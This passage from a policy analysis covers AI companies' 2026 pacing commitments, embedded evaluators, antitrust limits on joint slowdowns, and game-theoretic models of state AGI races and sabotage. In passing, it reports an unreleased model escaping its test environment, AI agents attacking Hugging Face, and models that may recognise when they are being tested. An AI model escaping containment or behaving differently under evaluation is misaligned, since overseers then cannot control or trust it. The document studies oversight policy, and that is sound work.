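The evidence about OpenAI is harder to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded Preparedness, its risk-assessment team, at the end of July, only weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market flotation, and that nobody seemed to have lost their job. On August 18 OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the leaders of its research on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story.

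In both accounts, senior staff in different groups now handle different dangers. Specialists might do better work that way, but they might also miss a danger that falls between their subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skill to escape control. Neither account establishes whether anyone at OpenAI can hold back a release when the sales staff want it, which matters more than whether the old team still exists.

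### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies safer. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice works and others copy it. Much of the pressure comes through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

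He admits to a tension in this strategy. A company influences others more if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the field. The race model offers a way to weigh the two effects. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, four teams face a 75% chance of disaster, and a fifth raises it to 80%. If a good reputation wins back half the speed that every team loses by taking precautions, the risk with five teams falls to 60%. Adding a fifth team lowers the risk only if the arrival of such a company wins back more than a fifth of the lost speed. Nobody has measured that share for real AI companies.

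Events since September partly support Amodei. Within hours of his promise to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to *阿莫迪的响指*, by the Chinese business publication 锦缎 (2026). The White House's accord with the industry then recommended similar steps. But admitting evaluators is easier than stopping work on a model. Anthropic's promise to pause was much harder to keep, and the company abandoned it, citing its competitors.

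锦缎 also suspects a commercial motive. It accepts that the dangers are real, but notes that Amodei called for a slower pace in September, when Anthropic's growth was slowing and the company was close to going public. Investors who might have questioned the slowdown could now see it as a bold choice. Outside evaluators would also reassure banks and hospitals that wanted a supplier they could trust. This motive could explain the timing of the September call, but it explains the November delay less well, because Anthropic had sold its shares by then.

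O'Sullivan objects that the story of an inevitable superintelligence serves the companies, and this objection would apply even if Amodei were sincere. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* he adds that the story draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and unfair automated decisions. He is right that Amodei's strategy assumes that others will build powerful AI anyway. An outsider who rejects that assumption has little reason to welcome another company building it. But a warning can be true even if it serves the person who gives it. Some of the best evidence of danger comes from hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which does not need to attract investors.

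Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks it is a mistake to rely on his sincerity. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf argues that those supervisors are there because governments require them and enforce the requirement with heavy fines. He also expects that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its engineers' pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one paid more by the company's backers will depend on them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, an energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

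METR's work at Anthropic has gone better than that comparison suggests. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold. Arthur Andersen gave investors no such warning about Enron. Yet METR could not order Anthropic to do anything, and it had access only because Anthropic allowed it. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators, which would meet part of Karpf's objection. Karpf still would not let the industry design the rules. He points to Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the agency could do much more, without waiting for Congress, to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

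## Whether rival companies can agree to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted to develop AI more slowly. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, but companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

### What the companies promised

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI, on its own, paused the training of frontier models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that at a staff meeting Altman then discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

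Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He had seen little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Amodei compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

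1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting evaluators, which does not by itself slow development. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) called the company's unilateral measures modest. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Altman went furthest by promising to admit evaluators too, while the other supporters only stated their opinions. *'We Are Unapologetically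 On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reported that he also supported shared standards but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI among the signatories, and Anthropic says it also signed. The companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars*, 2026). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and its reported terms do not limit how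 fast anyone may develop AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which has often treated broken privacy promises as deception, might still act against a signatory that broke a commitment, but only if the commitment was specific enough for a breach to be identified.

The companies announced further measures on November 30. Anthropic, which had already delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model, added a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. It was also moving more than 100 staff, including several of its most senior capability leads, to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic could drop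 them.

Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay that called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Parekh points out in the second part of his analysis that OpenAI names no waiting period, government role or means of enforcement.

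| Company | What it has done or promised | What remains opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; 14-day wait; pretraining delayed by at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models paused | The law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Promise to admit evaluators; training of its most capable models paused in September | Superintelligence needs limits relative to people |
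| Google | Outside audits under the Accord | Hassabis's support for pacing |
| xAI | Outside audits under the Accord | Musk's support for pacing |

Support for pacing has not stopped companies from using AI to improve AI. Constantin reports that on November 29, Google DeepMind attributed the latest Gemini model's large gains to self-improvement.

### What embedded evaluators can check

A company has little reason to slow down with its rivals if it cannot tell whether they are keeping their promises. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He therefore considers evaluators key to verifying any agreement.

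Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks and access to internal tools, roughly what the company's own risk assessors have. The terms appear in Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. In practice, the categories were wide enough to cover most of the key evidence in METR's November assessment.

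This access works well for checking promises about dates. An evaluator who can read computer logs and talk to engineers can find out whether a training run began in November or January, and whether researchers used a new model during its first 14 days. It is harder to establish whether the model is safe, because there is no agreed test. An evaluator could also miss a project that nobody mentions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

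Evaluators also have to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should hold no equity in the company they assess and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit, but Anthropic has also engaged the consultancy Accenture, whose main business includes helping companies adopt AI. The two firms announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude, so Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's success. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also admits that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying them.

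The bank examiners whom Amodei cites as a precedent can order changes, but even that power may not be enough to prevent a failure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time. METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners generally keep theirs confidential. Publication may be enough to expose a company that breaks a promise to its rivals, even if it can't make the company stop.

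### What competition law forbids

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts condemn some agreements outright. If rival bakers fix the price of bread, divide up the streets where each may sell or agree to bake fewer loaves, a prosecutor does not have to show that customers suffered, and the bakers cannot defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason": they examine the market and weigh the harm to competition against any benefits to it. They usually judge industry safety standards this way, because a common standard for electrical plugs, for example, can help customers and new producers.

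If AI companies agreed on how to test models for help with biological weapons, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. An agreement not to train larger models for 60 days would be legally riskier, because it resembles an agreement among bakers to bake less. The companies could argue that they were slowing research, not limiting the supply of an existing product, but agreements to slow innovation can also be illegal. In 1969 the Justice Department sued America's big carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled by promising not to conspire to delay it.

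A safety purpose does not automatically protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978. It held that under the rule of reason, defendants can show that an agreement helps competition, but they cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would do better to show that the agreement gave customers products they could trust, a benefit that courts can consider under the rule of reason.

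Under US antitrust law, executives who join a criminal conspiracy can go to prison for up to ten years, and customers who win a civil case recover three times their losses. But the rule against conspiracy applies only to agreements, so a company may slow down alone, even if it sees its rivals doing the same. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. Amodei and Altman could therefore jointly ask Congress for a waiting period, but they would take a legal risk if they agreed on one between themselves.

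### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

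The subscribers first have to show that an agreement existed. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest companies agreed to behave alike, not just that they did so. The subscribers can point to the speed of the endorsements and to Altman's earlier talk of coordinating a pause. The companies can reply that their leaders were debating public policy in the open, and that Amodei's request for a waiver suggests he had not yet made a deal. The companies have also acted differently since then. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, and OpenAI did not announce one.

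The subscribers would also have to show that they paid more or received a worse product because of the alleged agreement. That would be hard to show for September, when the only firm commitments concerned evaluators. The suit was less than three months old in early December, and antitrust cases often take longer than that to get a first ruling on whether they can proceed. Meanwhile, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates with rivals, even if the subscribers eventually lose.

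### A waiver, guidance or a law

Congress could exempt safety talks from antitrust law. It did something similar in 2015, when it allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can also approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow them gain a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. It would have to interpret the law broadly to cover a slowdown, because a slowdown withholds a product instead of supplying one.

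Guidance is quicker. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue similar opinions. In 2014 the two agencies jointly said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. But such statements cover only what the agencies expect to do and do not bind private plaintiffs, so guidance would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

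The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because people who meet to discuss when to release a model can easily go on to discuss its price. Guidance may be enough for companies to share test methods or accident reports, but they would need stronger protection to agree on a common waiting period.

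The cleanest solution is a law that orders every frontier company to wait. The companies would not need to agree on anything, and a company that cheated would answer to the government rather than to its rivals. Such a law would be hard to pass. Democrats take over Congress in January, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, as Stanton notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

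### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a law on companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private bodies test the models, and the government can block release, internal use or training.
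3. Embedded evaluators work at every frontier company.
4. A new model that is significantly more capable must wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company can use it to improve future models.
5. Models cannot pass certain thresholds of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

Dario Amodei wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas and would not let companies escape liability merely by complying, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

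The fourth element is the most unusual. It leaves older models free to help with research and restricts only the newest, so its effect depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose a new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of W days, the company completes work that the new model would have finished in W ÷ r days. The delay is therefore:

delay = W × (1 − 1/r)

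If r is 1.5, a 60-day wait results in a loss of 20 days and a 14-day wait in a loss of less than 5. If r is 4, the losses are 45 days and 10.5 days. The wait therefore slows development more as self-improvement becomes more powerful. It also limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next one, to about 6 with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait, but it does not limit how large each improvement can be.

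Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week pretraining delay adds only two or three days in this model because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All the estimates are very uncertain, but the waiting period Amodei proposes would provide only a small part of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in his first essay to make AI safer.

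A regulator would also have to decide which models count as "significantly" more capable. If it looked only at major releases, a company could make many small improvements and never wait. OpenAI has suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Downes mentions this suggestion, and Parekh reports that Amodei welcomed it. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower score is better. However, a limit based on perplexity alone would miss gains from further training in programming or more time to reason, both of which can make a model a better researcher without making it better at predicting text.

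Regulators could try to measure how much AI speeds up research, but the plausible range in METR's estimate for Anthropic was too wide for a legal limit. A waiting period would be easier to check because evaluators only need to look at how a company uses a model. Even then, the line between permitted and prohibited uses is unclear, because Anthropic's 14-day rule still allows safety work, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher. The 14 days also start after training, so the rule would need to specify whether researchers may use a partly trained version before then.

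The fifth element would need a measure of safety as well as capability. Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on the computing power companies use for research, because thresholds reward companies for making models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether safeguards have kept up with a model that may recognise when it is being tested. Parekh thinks the second and fifth elements together come close to a licence to train.

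### Objections

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, argues that companies are free to slow down alone. He is right about the law, and Anthropic has shown that it is possible. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). But Anthropic chose to wait 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. The difference roughly indicates how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that paused alone for half a year might lose the lead to another.

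Other critics suspect that the companies would benefit from slowing down together. When Amodei published his first essay, Karpf noted, Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A company in the lead benefits from a rule that makes it harder for rivals to overtake it. Earlier, in June, after Anthropic floated a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not consider it "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic's later delays are evidence that its calls were more than talk, but they do not settle whether it would support a rule that took away its lead. A cartel might also raise prices even if it operated openly. These are good reasons for a public authority to set any common limit, as Amodei now asks.

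Many people who fear superintelligence think that pacing is far too weak. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei offers to slow to 85. If AI escapes control after six more generations of models, as Häggström assumes, six 14-day waits would delay this by 84 days. By the formula above, 84 days is a maximum, since research continues during the waits. Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. That would sacrifice Anthropic's influence over the field, but he argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome.

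Lifland would start with a pause, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a deal among American companies would not give them enough time unless China slowed down too.

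## When states race and when they hold back

A government that slows its own AI companies has to consider what other governments will do. While a company that misjudges its rivals may lose customers, a state may fear for its independence. That fear leads some people who consider superintelligence dangerous to argue for building it first.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". He warns that an authoritarian government could use it to conquer other countries and control its own people completely, and he thinks China has a clear path to being competitive. He also expects a lead to make AI safer, because a country that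 is far ahead can stop to test its models without being overtaken, which it can't do in a tight race.

Even a government that fears losing control of AI may decide to build it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of why a state might do it. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate everyone else. Building is then the safer choice for the United States. That changes only if Washington can influence what China does, for example through an agreement that cuts the 20% to less than 10%.

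This way of thinking has reached Congress through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises it. In November 2024, the commission recommended acquiring AGI through a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how advanced their rivals are and so assume the worst. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that faster and more open development would shorten that period. Miles Brundage thinks haste makes developers cut corners. He points out that outside testers now get days or weeks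 with a new model, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months.

Kreps's argument depends on openness, but she admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that faster progress can make developers more secretive. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of uncertainty but give each side less time to find out what the other was doing.

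A lead also does little good unless the leader is willing to use it. *Winning Arms Races* gives the example of the American nuclear monopoly, which ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow before then. That might have preserved the monopoly, but the United States was never going to do it. People who want to win the race to AGI should be able to say what the winner would do next. If the plan is to use the lead for safety work, the leader would have to slow down just when its rivals were trying hardest to catch up.

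### A model with two states

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, turn the argument into a simple mathematical model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two states each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to develop AGI cautiously or to race. Exactly one gets there first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, the cautious state wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either state races, both also lose c, which stands for dangers such as losing control of AI, new weapons or war.

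Suppose the rival is cautious. A state that is also cautious can expect the average of A and B, while a state that races can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the benefit of racing:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If one state races, both suffer c whatever the other does, so c doesn't affect the other's choice. Racing is then better for the other state by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive, so a state never wants to be cautious alone. It wants to race alone only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than c.

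If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the better odds from racing are worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows what a state can expect when c is below 16 and when it is above.

| The state's choice | c = 10, rival cautious | c = 10, rival races | c = 25, rival cautious | c = 25, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 34 | 60 | 19 |
| Race | 66 | 50 | 51 | 35 |

When c = 10, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being cautious. A promise to be cautious does little to help, because a state that believed its rival's promise would still race, to get 66 rather than 60.

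With c = 25, a state that expects caution from its rival prefers to be cautious too, because racing alone would bring it only 51. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable if each state expects the other to do the same. Two governments that would both prefer restraint can still end up racing, with 35 each, because neither trusts the other.

The same figures show how much trust they need. Caution gains a state 9 if its rival is cautious and loses it 16 if its rival races, so it has to be at least 64% sure of its rival. In general, the confidence it needs is:

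(0.5 − x)(A − B) ÷ c

If c were 50, a probability of 32% would be enough to make caution worthwhile. If c were 10, the formula would give 160%, so caution would not be worthwhile even with complete certainty.

Aschenbrenner's readers might object that B = 20 is far too high a value for second place. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, but a state that expects the winner to conquer it would put B well below zero. With B = −100, the benefit of better odds rises from 16 to 40, and both examples in the table become prisoner's dilemmas. So two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about racing if they expect different things to happen to the loser.

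### Why repetition helps less than usual

Governments can change course every few months, and repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate. Two fishing villages may each limit their catch because if one cheated this year, the other would stop holding back too, and the lake would end up empty. The threat of retaliation doesn't work if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both sides cheat then. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. If there is no known last round, patient players can keep cooperating indefinitely.

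In the repeated version of the model, the game ends in whichever round AGI arrives, and nobody can predict which round that will be. If AGI arrives while one state is cheating, that state benefits from its better odds and its rival never gets the chance to punish it.

Suppose both states are cautious until one of them cheats, and both race ever after. Let a be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and leave out the income that AI earns along the way. Restraint then holds if:

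c > a × (0.5 − x)(A − B)

A state that cheats exposes itself to the danger c permanently, because its rival will race from then on. Its odds improve for only one round, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. With the figures above and c = 10, the states keep holding back as long as a is below 62.5%, even though they would race if they could choose only once.

A round lasts as long as a state takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any month and each state can detect cheating within a month, the better odds are worth only 1.6, so cheating is not worthwhile. If detection takes ten months, there is a 65% chance that AGI arrives first, and cheating becomes barely worthwhile. As AGI gets closer, states have to detect cheating faster to maintain the same restraint.

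This result is probably too optimistic. In the model, a cheater loses its whole head start as soon as its rival responds, but ten months of extra research would not disappear. Racing in the model also affects who gets AGI first, but not when it arrives. If racing made AGI arrive sooner, there would be less time for retaliation.

Earnings from AI on the way to AGI can make restraint easier or harder for states to keep up. If careful AI makes better products, each extra month of restraint brings in money, so a state has more to lose by ending it. If fast development earns more, as competition between companies suggests, restraint becomes harder to maintain.

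### When winning is also dangerous

In the RAND model, the harm c is fixed and does not depend on the size of the prize. Katzke and Futerman think the two are closely connected, because a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also endanger the state that built it.

They first argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage in war only if it arrived suddenly and could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up. But a nuclear power that saw its deterrent about to become useless would have good reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres. To avoid this, the leading state would need a rival that was unaware of the danger, deceived about the project's progress or confident of winning. There is no need to race against an unaware rival, because it is not racing. Deception is difficult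 because others can see huge data centres and their electricity use. If the rival expects to win, the race is close and leaves no time to spare for safety.

The same leap would make it harder to keep control of the system. Researchers would have little time to find new safeguards between one level of ability and the next, and any system that could defeat the armies of the great powers could also defeat its makers. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overpower their own government, so an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

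In the RAND formula, if the harm grows in proportion to the prize, so that c = k(A − B), the prize cancels out and racing dominates only when 0.5 − x is greater than k. With x = 0.3, any harm above a fifth of the prize produces a coordination game, whether the prize is 80 or 8,000. Anyone who argues for racing because the stakes are enormous would then have to show that the harm does not grow with them.

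Katzke and Futerman call this kind of coordination game a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, although their printed table swaps those two numbers. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if a state is more than about 11% sure that its rival will do the same. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. That follows if mutual racing is nearly as bad as in their example, but in the RAND example with c = 25, the required confidence was 64%.

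The argument works less well for the concentration of power. A president or party leader who expected to control the superintelligence might see that concentration as a benefit, even though it would harm other citizens. The assumption that states act to protect their survival doesn't account for this difference between a country's interests and those of the people who run it.

Some people who want a complete halt make a related argument, for which a simpler calculation is enough. Suppose that if neither state builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A state that builds one gains W if it works and loses D in a catastrophe, which has probability p. When its rival has stopped, the state gains by building only if:

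p < W ÷ (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone makes sense only when the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the risk must be below 1%. This formula doesn't include the cost of losing the race, because a state can't lose to a rival that has dropped out. In the RAND model, someone always develops AGI, however cautious both states are, so each state still has reason to fear coming second. A mutual halt would therefore remove a reason to race that remains when both states only slow down.

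But how bad losing would be does matter when a state is unsure whether its rival has stopped. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a state should stop when it is at least 44% sure that its rival has. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be at least 80% sure. Aschenbrenner's fear of conquest would therefore make a halt harder to agree on, even for two governments that would both prefer one.

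### Sabotage

Besides choosing their own speed, states can slow their rivals down, for example by hacking data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this threat to keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this, no state would try. They compare it with the Cold War, when both superpowers could destroy each other and neither dared to attack.

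The threat could work in the RAND example. With c = 10, a state gains 6 by racing against a cautious rival. A 50% chance of an attack that lowered its payoff by 15 would more than cancel this gain and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But the rival would have to attack only a state that was racing.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that states may not be so selective. In its one-round model of the United States and China, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each state does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. The RAND prizes can illustrate this, though the numbers are not Root's. Suppose sabotage lowers a state's payoff by 5 but raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. A state that sabotages a peaceful rival gets 71 on average, and the rival gets 44. If both sabotage, their chances return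 to 50% and each gets 55, instead of the 60 each would get without sabotage.

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the situation less stable. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition could support restraint. Repeated rounds give a state more chances to punish cheating, but also more chances to attack. When Root includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, he finds that both states could have a reason to cooperate on stopping dangerous AI from spreading.

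Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes the forecast that states will sabotage one another from the recommendation that they plan on it. A government could accept the forecast and still see sabotage as a danger to reduce.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks relying on the threat of preventive sabotage would be a mistake. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Governments would have no clear threshold for attacking and poor intelligence about their rival's progress. The first state to reach superintelligence might also be able to block the attack. Mazarr points out that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas preventive sabotage would require states to keep watching for the moment to strike.

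These objections are stronger against bombing than against hacking. A cyberattack that ruined a few months of training would need far fewer resources, and the victim might not know whom to blame. But an attack small enough to hide may be too small to stop a determined rival. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter, because a state that was losing the race might be happy to see both countries' AI industries damaged.

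### Making second place survivable

A government could also try to make losing the race less harmful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to survive the transition to AGI whoever gets there first. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-based weapons, so that an attack would be less tempting and a rival's breakthrough less frightening. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes a similar strategy but would add formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

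James Fearon gives the most detailed argument in Kreps and colleagues' collection against the assumption that whoever gets AGI first wins everything and keeps it. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI would change this only if it allowed a state to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to stop every one the enemy launched.

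Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, and it could never test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or move submarines into lakes such as Superior or Baikal. If the attacker had a perfect missile shield, the defender could smuggle bombs into its cities. Fearon also suggests protecting military orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since found weaknesses in cryptography that cast some doubt on the encryption, but no computer can break a truly random code that its users keep secret and use only once.

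His conclusion is limited to the conquest of a nuclear power. He accepts that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, and a country with AGI might still become far richer than others. He also expects AGI to make it easier for individuals and small groups to obtain biological weapons, which nuclear deterrence does little to prevent.

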